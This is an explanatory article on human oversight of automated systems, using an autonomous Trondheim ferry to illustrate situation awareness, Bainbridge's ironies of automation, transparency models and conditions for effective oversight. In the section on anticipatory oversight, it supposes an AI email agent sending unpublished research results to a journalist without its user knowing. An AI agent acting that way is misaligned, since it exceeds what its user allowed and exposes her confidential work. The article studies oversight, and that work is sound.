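# Human oversight and transparency in automated systems: where they overlap and where they differ

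## Why do automated systems still need people to watch over them?

Machines now do much of the work of flying aircraft, running power stations and steering ships. Most of them still have a person in charge who watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong, a job known as human oversight. Oversight depends on how well that person can see what the system is doing and why, which researchers discuss as transparency and explainability. The subject belongs to human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Several of its basic ideas come from the cockpits and control rooms of the 1970s and 1980s.

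The milliAmpere 2, a small electric ferry in Trondheim, Norway, crosses a city canal by itself, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to avoid structures and other boats. It took at most 12 passengers at a time during its public trial, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *NTNU trials world’s first urban autonomous passenger ferry*. New Atlas reported that an operator in a control room on land can watch through the same sensors and take manual control remotely. In a trial with another ferry, Stockholm's MF Estelle, the supervisors sat about 600 km away in Trondheim, in front of a copy of the ferry's own bridge system, according to New Atlas. Nordic Labour Journal's *The Norwegian automated ferry that can be operated as easily as a lift* describes one person with maritime skills monitoring several ferries from a single room, and compares the job to air traffic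 control.

NTNU, the Norwegian university behind the Trondheim ferry, says on the page of a project to run such ferries with no navigator aboard that automation inevitably fails at some point or meets something unexpected, and that a human navigator then has to act fast. There are also economic and political reasons to keep people involved. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that some modes of operation cost more to automate than the product is worth, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

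### Supervisory control and the degree of automation

In what researchers call supervisory control, automation runs a process while a person sets goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. For example, the shore operator of an automated ferry sets its task, watches it carry the task out, and takes the controls only if something looks wrong.

How much work is left for her depends on what the engineers have automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages, in plain words sensing, analysing, deciding and acting. Suppose a kayak enters the canal. Radar and cameras detect it (sensing). Software calculates that the kayak's course will cross the ferry's (analysing), selects slowing down rather than turning away (deciding), and reduces the thrust (acting). A person could do any of these instead.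 A less automated ferry might show the kayak on a screen and leave the rest to her.

Each stage also has levels. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) illustrates them with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. At the analysing stage, a low-level aid displays all the nearby aircraft, while a high-level one displays only the likeliest threat. At the deciding stage, a low-level aid offers a choice, "climb or turn left", while a high-level one commands a climb. Stage and level together make up the degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages.

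Systems can sometimes be ranked by their degree of automation, but the differences between them cannot be measured. Other things being equal, a ferry that senses, analyses and decides is more automated than one that only senses and analyses, but nobody can say that it is twice as automated. Two systems cannot be ranked if one does more at an early stage and the other does a little at a later one.

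### Three levels of situation awareness

A supervisor who may have to take over needs a current picture of what is going on. The standard term for it is situation awareness, and the usual definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels:

- *Perception* of the relevant facts. The shore operator sees the kayak on her screen, and sees that the ferry is holding its speed.
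- *Comprehension* of what they mean. She realises that the kayak is on a crossing course and that the ferry's software has not registered it as an obstacle.
- *Projection* of what comes next. She foresees that the two will meet in mid-canal unless the ferry slows within the next few seconds.

In the second example, an operator can know exactly where every boat is and still misjudge the danger because she wrongly assumes that the ferry's software has detected the kayak.

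The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. But *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reports that across 37 studies, people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. An operator who does not notice that her understanding of the situation is out of date has no reason to update it. The paper also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported growing more complacent. Both can be true, since a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more but may also stop bothering to.

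### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, argued that people may matter more as automation improves. Her paper deals mainly with process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. She wrote that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and operators no longer do the easy everyday work that would have kept them in practice.

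Manual skills are the first to fade without use, especially the fine sense of when and how hard to push. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects. A veteran who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. When she takes over, something is probably already wrong, and the job calls for more skill than usual.

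Knowledge fades as well. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute for that practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The same concern applies to the ferry, because its first shore operators can bring years of experience at sea, while their successors may never have docked a boat in a crosswind.

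An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do so and has to decide on minimal information. A ferry crosses a city canal in less than a quarter of an hour, and an operator monitoring several ferries may have been watching a different one.

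Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms help, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, and they now ask a person to check those decisions. That person cannot follow the calculations in real time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task".

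She suggested remedies, including a period of hands-on control in every shift or regular practice on a simulator. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so simulator practice has to teach general strategies. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training one.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument that draws on other people's studies and on observation of plants. Experiments supported what it said about the limits of vigilance and its central claim that watching is harder than doing, but its fear about the next generation of operators was a forecast. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites a finding by Wickens and a colleague that operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored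 an automated one. Strauch, who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, judged in 2017 that the problems Bainbridge raised remained unsolved.

### The automation conundrum

Bainbridge's ironies concern what automation does to the operator's task, while Endsley focused on reliability. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she described an "automation conundrum" in which the people overseeing a system become less likely to be aware of critical information, and less able to take over when needed, as designers add automation and make it more reliable and robust. By more automation she means more automated functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation and longer sequences of tasks. Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to poor displays, to lapses of vigilance and growing complacency, and to people being less engaged with a task they are not doing themselves.

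Engineers cannot solve the problem of inattentive operators by improving the software, because those improvements are part of the cause. An operator stays alert when a ferry needs help every hour, but not when it needs help once a year.

Better automation can make the ferry safer even as its operator gets worse at her job. In an invented example, the software fails on one crossing in 1,000 and the operator rescues nine failures out of ten, so one crossing in 10,000 ends badly. If the software improves until it fails only once in 10,000 crossings, and the operator, now out of practice, rescues only half of those failures, one crossing in 20,000 ends badly. The conundrum matters when a company or a regulator treats the operator as the safeguard that makes the ferry acceptable, because that safeguard has weakened.

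### What the experiments found

Wickens calls the trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. He describes an experiment with a simulated robot arm of the kind NASA uses. Volunteers moved the arm by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was right for six runs, and people did better the more automation they had. On the seventh run, the line led into a table, the proximity warning also failed, and the autopilot group did worst. The guidance line alone gave some of the benefit when it was right and did very little harm when it was wrong.

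The broadest test is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes how they gathered 18 studies that each compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the systems within each study by degree of automation, ranked the results, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

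| Outcome | Studies with data | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance when people had to take over the task. Situation awareness also declined on average, but the results were mixed. Five studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain, and Wickens calls the effect weak though significant.

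The loss became marked when systems went from analysing to deciding. In the six studies that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people remember and understand better what they have chosen for themselves. An operator who picks the ferry's manoeuvre, even from a list prepared by the software, stays more aware of the situation than one who watches the software pick. This is useful advice for designers, but the −0.90 figure is based on little data. As far as the published correlations show, only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin group.

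Fourteen of the 18 studies used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such data could guide design for complex workplaces. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, and the predicted loss after a failure did not appear.

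Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automated aid kept working. The awareness questionnaire asked which readings mattered, not what they were. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the crews did rate themselves as feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. The objections about the questionnaire and the number of crews seem strong. The one about the valve is weaker, because a supervisor has to cope with trouble wherever it starts. Wickens and his colleagues concede that it is still an open question whether the effect holds in real, complex workplaces.

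Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, observe that generative AI automates all four stages at once, for untrained people in any domain they choose. Earlier research studied operators trained for a bounded task, and nobody yet knows whether its findings apply to these users.

The evidence about the shore operator is therefore suggestive and indirect. She is a professional like the nuclear crews, but she works alone, has long quiet stretches, and divides her attention among several ferries. One would expect the trade-off to appear in these conditions.

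A person supervising an automated ferry can make a difference only if she knows what is happening and can do something about it. She can have one without the other. She may see a kayak near the ferry perfectly well but not have steered a boat for a year, or she may be an excellent pilot with working controls who was looking at another screen. The field's terms don't cleanly separate knowing from acting. Transparency and explainability mostly concern knowing, but people use "oversight" both for watching alone and for watching with the power to intervene. Situation awareness also involves action, because projecting what the ferry will do next includes projecting what it will do if she takes the controls.

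## What do transparency and explainability mean?

In research on people and automation, transparency usually means the degree to which a system lets its operator see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Explainability means a system's ability to give reasons for a particular output or action, usually after the fact. For example, an automated ferry is transparent in one respect if its operator on shore can see on her screen that it is about to slow down for a kayak, and explainable if she can find out that evening why it slowed down.

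Many authors use the words differently. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, reviewed research on robots that share tasks with people and called transparency a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's name for a word with several meanings packed into it. They sorted the meanings into categories:

- *Observability and predictability.* The user understands what the machine is doing and can foresee its next move.
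- *A property of the interface.* Transparency belongs to the operator's screen, which may present the machine's behaviour well or badly.
- *Explainability.* The machine offers explanations of its actions, often in ordinary language.
- *Mechanical transparency.* An exoskeleton follows its wearer's movements without resisting them, or a remote-controlled robot gives its operator the feeling of handling distant objects directly.
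- *Traceability.* Investigators can work out how and why an accident happened, for instance from an "ethical black box" modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder.

Observability, interface and explanation overlap. Designers want users to be able to observe and predict the machine, and they achieve this mainly through good interfaces and training. Explanations in ordinary language are a popular feature of such interfaces. Traceability mostly serves investigators, certifiers and lawyers. Mechanical transparency differs most from the others, because users do not notice a mechanically transparent machine at all.

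### Seeing into and seeing through

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call the two opposite senses of transparency "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". With seeing-through, the user seems to deal directly with the task and doesn't notice the technology, much as people look through a window pane without noticing the glass. With seeing-into, the user can see the machine's goals, workings and limits, much as people can see the wheels turning in a watch with a glass back.

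The shore operator needs both kinds of transparency, at different moments. While the software steers, she needs to see into it. Once she takes manual control, she would rather forget the technology between her and the canal, and the ferry should respond as if she were standing at its wheel. Alonso and de la Puente point out that connection delays spoil that impression. A supplier of "transparent" remote controls and a supplier of "transparent" automation therefore promise opposite things. To avoid the confusion, Skraaning and colleagues suggest reviving "apparency", a word from 1978, for the seeing-into sense, although they mostly write "seeing-into transparency" themselves.

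They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can go wrong when designers choose seeing-through. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically, without notifying the pilots, so that the new model would handle like the old ones. Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manual and the transition training. Early in the design, it had considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed. On two flights, a faulty sensor falsely indicated too steep a climb, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crews tried to counter a hidden system they could not make sense of. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

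Yet hidden automation is often the right choice. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how it works. Whether automation can stay hidden seems to depend on whether a person may ever have to correct it. Boeing assumed that nobody would have to correct MCAS. That assumption is easier to check after an accident than before one, and Skraaning and colleagues found no guidance for designers on when to hide automation and when to show it. They add in a footnote that seeing into a machine does not mean being able to control it.

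### What a transparent display shows

Human factors researchers generally mean seeing-into when they speak of transparency. The model that has dominated their work comes from a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. An agent, in this literature, is a robot or a piece of software that acts with some independence. The model takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) and sets out what an agent has to convey to support each of them. For the ferry and the kayak, the display might look like this, with invented readings:

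| Level | What the system conveys | What the ferry's display might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and plans | Automatic mode. Crossing to east quay at 3 knots. Kayak 40 metres ahead, to the right. Next action: slow to 1 knot. |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and options it takes into account | Slowing because the kayak's course crosses the ferry's. Turning left ruled out: moored boats. |
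| 3 | Its predictions, the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty of all these | Kayak should pass about 25 metres ahead in 20 seconds. Arrival about 15 seconds late. Kayak's course uncertain. |

The operator learns from level 1 that the ferry has detected the kayak and is about to slow down. Without level 2, she might wonder why the ferry doesn't steer around the kayak, then take over and steer straight towards the moored boats. Level 3 gives her a prediction she can check. If the kayak is still in front of the ferry after 20 seconds, the prediction was wrong and she should look more closely.

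These levels borrow their structure from Endsley's but describe information on a screen, whereas hers describe what a person has grasped. Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before, but Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, call the transparency model's levels independent. A designer could show where the kayak will be in 20 seconds without giving any reasons. An operator could also have all three levels on screen and take in none of them.

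The display also cannot show what the software has missed. If the ferry's software has not detected the kayak, an accurate account of the software's state would show an empty canal, clear reasoning and a confident prediction of arriving on time. The operator can catch the error only by comparing this account with the camera picture. The National Academies note that both Endsley and Wickens recommend showing people which parts of the situation, down to the raw data, the system is taking into account. For the ferry, that could mean drawing a box around each detected boat on the live video, so that a kayak without a box stands out.

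Uncertainty is hard to place in the model. Chen and her colleagues put it at level 3 because predictions depend on things that nobody knows exactly. But the operator may also be unsure about the present, such as whether a radar echo is a kayak or a floating log. The National Academies describe an alternative scheme by Endsley and Jones that includes uncertainty at every level: in the data, their interpretation and the forecast. It also adds uncertainty about whether the chosen action will work. Some experimenters who used the three-level model later separated uncertainty from level 3 and tested it as an additional element.

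Skraaning and colleagues complain that the model's content is ambiguous and that designers, including some at the laboratory where it originated, have put the same kind of information at different levels. For example, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a display for a robotic pack mule. The version meant to contain only level 1 information also showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which seems to belong at level 2. If one team's level 1 includes what another team puts at level 2, their experiments do not test the same thing. Designers can still use the model as a checklist to see whether a screen covers the present, the reasons and the future.

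In 2018 Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended the model so that information flows both ways. In their example, an agent shows the operator that its plan accounts for three constraints. The operator, who has intelligence reports that the agent lacks, sees that one constraint does not matter and tells the agent to ignore it. On the ferry, she might notice that the software is avoiding a "boat" that she recognises as a buoy, and correct the label. This lets her direct the system as well as see into it, so "transparency" has begun to cover some of what other authors would call control.

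### What the system conveys about its operator

Lyons (2013), a US Air Force researcher, had already argued for a two-way idea of transparency in *Being Transparent about Transparency*. He thought earlier work had defined the term too narrowly, as explanations for odd behaviour, figures about reliability or accounts of how a system analyses data. He distinguished "robot-to-human" transparency, which concerns the machine and its model of the world, from "robot-of-human" transparency, which concerns the machine's model of the person and of their work together.

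Robot-to-human transparency covers the machine's purpose, task, method of analysis and surroundings. The ferry's operator should know what the ferry is for and the general rules it follows. If its software can override a command from shore, she should know when and why that might happen. During a crossing, she should be able to see which part of the task the ferry has reached and whether conditions make its sensors less reliable. She should know how it combines radar, camera and lidar data, so that she can judge how far to trust it when low sun blinds the cameras. The system should also give her its assessment of the wind, traffic and time available.

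Robot-of-human transparency covers the division of labour and the operator's condition. The display might show that the software is handling the crossing but she is to supervise the docking, or that the system has registered her as inactive for ten minutes. A camera that detects drowsiness is not enough on Lyons's definition, because the system also has to tell her what it has detected. She can then correct it when it is wrong. If the software has handed her the docking and she thinks it is still automatic, nobody is docking the ferry, and she can discover this only if the system shows that the task is now hers. Alonso and de la Puente report that the term has not spread widely, though other researchers work on the idea without using the name.

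Besides information on a screen, Lyons names training as the other way to provide transparency, and considers it crucial for understanding a robot's purpose and methods of analysis. These change slowly, so an operator can learn them before her first shift, but she needs to see fast-changing information, such as the position of a kayak, while she works.

### Transparency now, explanation afterwards

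Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, also uses timing to distinguish transparency from explainability. Transparency works in real time, as part of the interface the operator is already using, and covers everything she needs for a shared picture of the situation. Explainability often looks backward, focuses on why, and is provided separately from the system's actions and outputs. Endsley writes in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* that situation awareness needs displays that are "current and prospective", whereas explainable AI is mainly retrospective and helps people build mental models, their lasting ideas of how a system works.

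Suppose the ferry stops in the middle of the canal. The display shows that the ferry is waiting for a kayak and should move again in 20 seconds, so the operator leaves the controls alone. After the shift, she reads an explanation that the software gives paddled craft more room than motorboats because paddlers change course without warning. The explanation comes too late to affect how she responds to that kayak, but she will not be surprised the next time the ferry stops unusually early.

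The National Academies make a similar distinction based on time, but they treat explainability as one of two components of transparency, along with display transparency. They judge that people in fast-moving operations have to decide mainly from the display, because nobody can absorb a long explanation while busy. When there is time to read and think, an explanation can affect the decision itself, as when a shore operator approves a new route before departure. The committee also mentions explanations that someone gives in advance because they expect a question, so explanations are usually, but not always, "backward-looking".

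Other authors treat explanation as what makes a machine transparent. Alonso and de la Puente quote one such definition, from Kim and Hinds: "Transparency is the robot offering explanations of its actions." *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a Delft dissertation, keeps the two terms apart but distinguishes them by content instead of time. In a framework that Verhagen and two colleagues first published in 2021, transparency means disclosing information, which answers "what" questions, while explainability means clarifying that information, which answers "how" and "why" questions.

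Verhagen gives the example of a rescue robot that discloses its goal of saving children first. A human teammate could interpret this in several ways, for example as a sign that the area is full of children. If the robot adds that children are the most vulnerable, the teammate no longer has to guess the reason. In Verhagen's terms, transparency makes an incomprehensible system interpretable, and explainability makes an interpretable system understandable. "Interpretable" and "understandable" describe what the user knows, while "transparent" and "explainable" describe what the system provides. Many definitions blur this difference. Some of the definitions that Alonso and de la Puente collected define transparency by what users understand, and others by what the machine exposes. If a ferry's operator fell asleep, the ferry would become less transparent by the first kind of definition but not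 by the second.

The two ways of distinguishing transparency from explainability give different results for one entry on the ferry's display, "slowing because the kayak's course crosses the ferry's". Verhagen would class it as explainability because it gives a reason. By Endsley's test it is transparency because it appears live on the operating display, and her list of what operators need to understand includes the logic behind the system's current behaviour. Chen and her colleagues would also call it transparency, at level 2. Sanneman and Shah apply the name "explainable AI" to all three levels, even to a plain report of what the system did, which Verhagen reclassifies as transparency.

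Skraaning and colleagues found a further usage among some computer scientists, who reserve "transparent" for models that people can understand because of how they are designed. They speak of explaining an opaque model, such as a deep neural network, after it has produced its output. In this usage, a ferry that recognises boats with a neural network is not transparent, however good its display. It can be transparent in Endsley's usage, because the operator may see what the network has detected and what the ferry will do about it, even if nobody can trace how the network arrived at the detection. Skraaning and colleagues suggest calling automation "translucent" when operators get a simplified rationale for what it does but not a full understanding of how it works.

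If any explanation counts as transparency, a company can call its ferry transparent because it produces a clear report after every crossing, even if the operator's screen shows nothing that would help her prevent a collision. Experiments on "transparency" are also hard to compare, because one may have tested a live display and another a written justification. Endsley's distinction, which is based on time, is more useful for oversight, because an operator can act only on information she receives while she can still affect the outcome. Verhagen's distinction is useful for identifying displays that give the operator plenty of facts but leave her to guess the reasons.

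### Miller's objection

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argued that showing operators as much live information as possible defeats the purpose of automation. People hand work to a machine partly to have less to think about. In most circumstances, he wrote, "humans cannot be aware of everything automation is doing" and why, if the automation is to save them any mental work. An operator who followed every detection, rejected manoeuvre and change of thrust would be repeating much of the work the ferry's system does, and for several ferries at once.

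Miller's remedy in 2014 was to base what the system communicates on how the task was delegated. When one person delegates a task to another, the instructions already establish much of what both can expect. The ferry's operator might tell it to cross, to stay at least 20 metres from other boats and to wait if it cannot. As long as it follows these instructions, it has little to report, but it should alert her if it can no longer keep the distance.

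He later proposed that much of the disclosure happen before or after a system is used. The National Academies cite a 2021 work of his for the view that people in demanding military operations will be too busy to review what an AI system is doing. The system would therefore have to be transparent beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings and reviews. The shore operator, for example, would learn how the ferry treats kayaks before her shift and review the day's odd manoeuvres afterwards.

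The objection is sound against displays that show everything, and Skraaning and colleagues agree that a radical seeing-into approach would almost certainly overload operators. It is weaker against what Endsley and Chen propose, since both would show only selected information that a person can take in quickly. Experiments on whether such displays add to workload have produced conflicting results. The reply about timing is also incomplete, because a briefing can cover the ferry's rules and known weaknesses but not the kayak that appears at ten past three, and a debriefing comes too late to prevent a collision.

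Machine learning makes it even harder to rely on briefings. Endsley points out that developers may update such systems every month, week or even day, so training operators once is not enough. An operator who learned in March how the ferry responds to kayaks may be wrong about it by April. The National Academies presented both positions without choosing between them, and called for research into which information people need during particular kinds of operation and which they can get before or afterwards. Lyons's categories suggest a rough split for the ferry. Training can cover its purpose and general methods, with a new briefing after each software update, while the screen has to show its current task, its surroundings and the division of labour.

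### Transparency that adapts

A display could also vary how much it shows. In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025) analysed 14 empirical articles on automation transparency. They found that the emphasis had moved from static, high transparency, where the system always shows a great deal, to adaptive transparency and explainability that fit the person and the situation. For example, the operator might see only the ferry's position and mode while the canal is empty. When a kayak approaches, the system's reasons and predictions would appear, in a shorter form if she were already dealing with trouble on another ferry.

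The sample is small, with only fourteen articles, and the authors chose them partly because their abstracts used the word "transparency". The trend is in what researchers now recommend, and it doesn't prove that adaptive displays work better. Verhagen lists adaptation to user and context as a common goal of the field, but argues that researchers must first find out under what conditions transparency and explanations help or harm.

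One simple way to fit the display to users is to let them choose how much it shows. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and found that operators who could choose their level of transparency did not use the automation more accurately than operators with a fixed level. This is evidence against leaving the choice to users, but it does not show whether a system could choose better for them.

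A system that chooses what to show an operator has to estimate how busy, tired or well informed she is. Lyons wanted machines to share this information with people. If the ferry's software wrongly judges that the operator is overloaded and removes details from the display, she loses information she had time to use, and nothing on the screen indicates that it is missing. A short notice such as "details hidden: high workload" would let her see the mistake and restore the details.

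## What counts as human oversight?

A good display gives the shore operator information, but she also needs working controls, enough attention to use them, and the will to do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turned these needs into a definition. They take human oversight to be the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence how it runs or what effects it has. They see reducing risk as its main purpose, so they ask what a person needs in order to reduce risk reliably. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

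- *Causal power.* She can really change the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about the situation, the risk and the actions that would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* She can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it.
- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests, such as those of the passengers.

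### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose a kayak is about to cross the ferry's path, and the operator on shore meets all four conditions except one.

If the overseer lacks causal power, she can see the kayak and press the button to slow the ferry, but her command never arrives because the connection carries only video. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a pseudo-option. A working stop button is a real option even when using it has bad consequences, such as stranding twelve passengers in mid-canal and earning her a complaint.

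She lacks epistemic access if the controls work but she has no reason to touch them, because the software has missed the kayak and low sun has washed out the camera picture. She also lacks it if she sees the kayak but doesn't know what to do, for example because nobody has told her that the stop button cuts the engines and leaves the ferry drifting. She needs only enough knowledge to prevent the collision.

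Without self-control, she understands the situation and her controls work, but after forty uneventful crossings she is no longer paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give almost the same example, a fleet of autonomous vehicles so dull to oversee that a normal person cannot stay focused. They also mention severe lack of sleep, drugs and seizures. The self-control condition makes Bainbridge's point about vigilance part of the definition of effective oversight. If nobody could stay alert in the job, the company has not provided effective oversight, however conscientious the person it hired.

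The person overseeing the ferry lacks fitting intentions if she is alert and able to slow it but leaves it to the kayaker to get out of the way because her manager pays a bonus for punctual crossings. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may also accept an output they doubt, if they think they could not justify the override.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a university's admissions software may only need the power to disregard its recommendations. Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is enough in a given case, which is what a company using an automated system would most want to know.

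### What transparency can supply

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer, and mark which of the four conditions each affects. Two factors, making the system understandable and presenting its inputs and outputs in a form people can grasp, correspond to transparency and explainability. Both affect only epistemic access. Options for intervening, such as a stop button or manual control, affect only causal power, while training can help with all four conditions.

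This mapping rests on argument, and its authors say that parts of it depend on context and need experiments. The argument is convincing for transparency. A display can show the operator that her connection has failed, but it cannot restore it. It can help with the other conditions indirectly. A message that she has been inactive for ten minutes, of the kind Lyons proposed, may bring her attention back, but only if she is able to respond.

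Transparency also cannot supply all of her epistemic access, because she needs to know about boats, currents and how kayakers behave as well as about the system. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see a system's answer before forming their own view tend to notice whatever agrees with it. For example, a judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant is more likely to rate the risk as high. An operator who reads "canal clear" on the display may look less carefully at the water.

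### Is an effective overseer a responsible one?

Sterz and colleagues sum up their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." They define a person as morally responsible for something if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. The equation follows from this definition, so we need to test whether the definition is a good one.

It gives sensible answers when a company blames an operator for something she could not prevent. If her command never reached the ferry, she is not responsible for the collision, even if her contract makes her "responsible for safety". *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, warns that users of AI agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures caused elsewhere. The institute has its own list of what effective oversight requires: knowledge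 of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over it, and timely intervention. The list divides both knowing and acting into two parts but has no separate entry for alertness or motivation. A company could therefore follow it by buying excellent screens and controls, yet still schedule twelve-hour shifts that leave operators too tired to stay alert.

The definition works less well when the overseer has impaired herself. An operator who comes to work drunk lacks self-control, so by the definition she is not responsible for failing to stop the ferry, but most people would hold her responsible. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she is responsible for getting drunk, since she met all three conditions when she started drinking.

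Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also worked on *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which deals with such cases directly. It discusses a research leader whose AI agent answers her email, handling dozens of items an hour. She cannot check each message, so she sets rules in advance, including when the agent must ask her. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that she is morally answerable for what the agent does, regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If the agent sent unpublished results to a journalist and she had no idea that it might, she would not be responsible for that message on the 2024 definition, but she would still have to answer for it on the 2026 account. The two are compatible if having to answer for an outcome differs from being able to prevent it, but then a company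 must say which it means when it calls someone responsible.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem for the equation. In its experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen displayed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI aid left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the group, and greyed out the rest. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was still available. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

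People with a single option made the best decisions and felt the least responsible. They also felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in decision quality or in how responsible they felt.

The experiment cannot refute the equation, because feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. But it shows that "effective" has two meanings. If effective oversight means fewer crashes, the aid made oversight more effective by taking away people's choices, and the equation fails. If it means that the overseer herself reduces the risk, the people with one option were barely overseeing, because the software had already made the decision. Sterz and colleagues need the second meaning. The experiment could not show how much a freer overseer helps when the aid is wrong, because the aid was wrong in only one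 round, and no action would have saved the drone in that round.

### A framework with two layers

The broadest recent account came from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law tried to agree on what human oversight is. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it.

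"Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the job. A passenger who happens to spot the kayak and shouts to the crew of another boat may prevent an accident, but she is not overseeing the ferry. Intervening includes correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision to someone else, and retraining or redesigning the system.

Gaube and colleagues divide the arrangement into two layers. The task layer contains the work, the AI system that does it, any people who work alongside the system, and the organisation around them. For the ferry, these are carrying passengers across the canal, the navigation software, perhaps a host on board, and the timetable and safety rules. The oversight layer contains the task of reducing risk, the people assigned to it, any tools that help them, and their own organisation. This layer includes the operator, her alarms and the control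 room's shift plan. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see the effect.

The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both. A radiologist who uses software to read scans works in the task layer, but she acts as an overseer when she notices that the software has missed a bleed and overrides its result.

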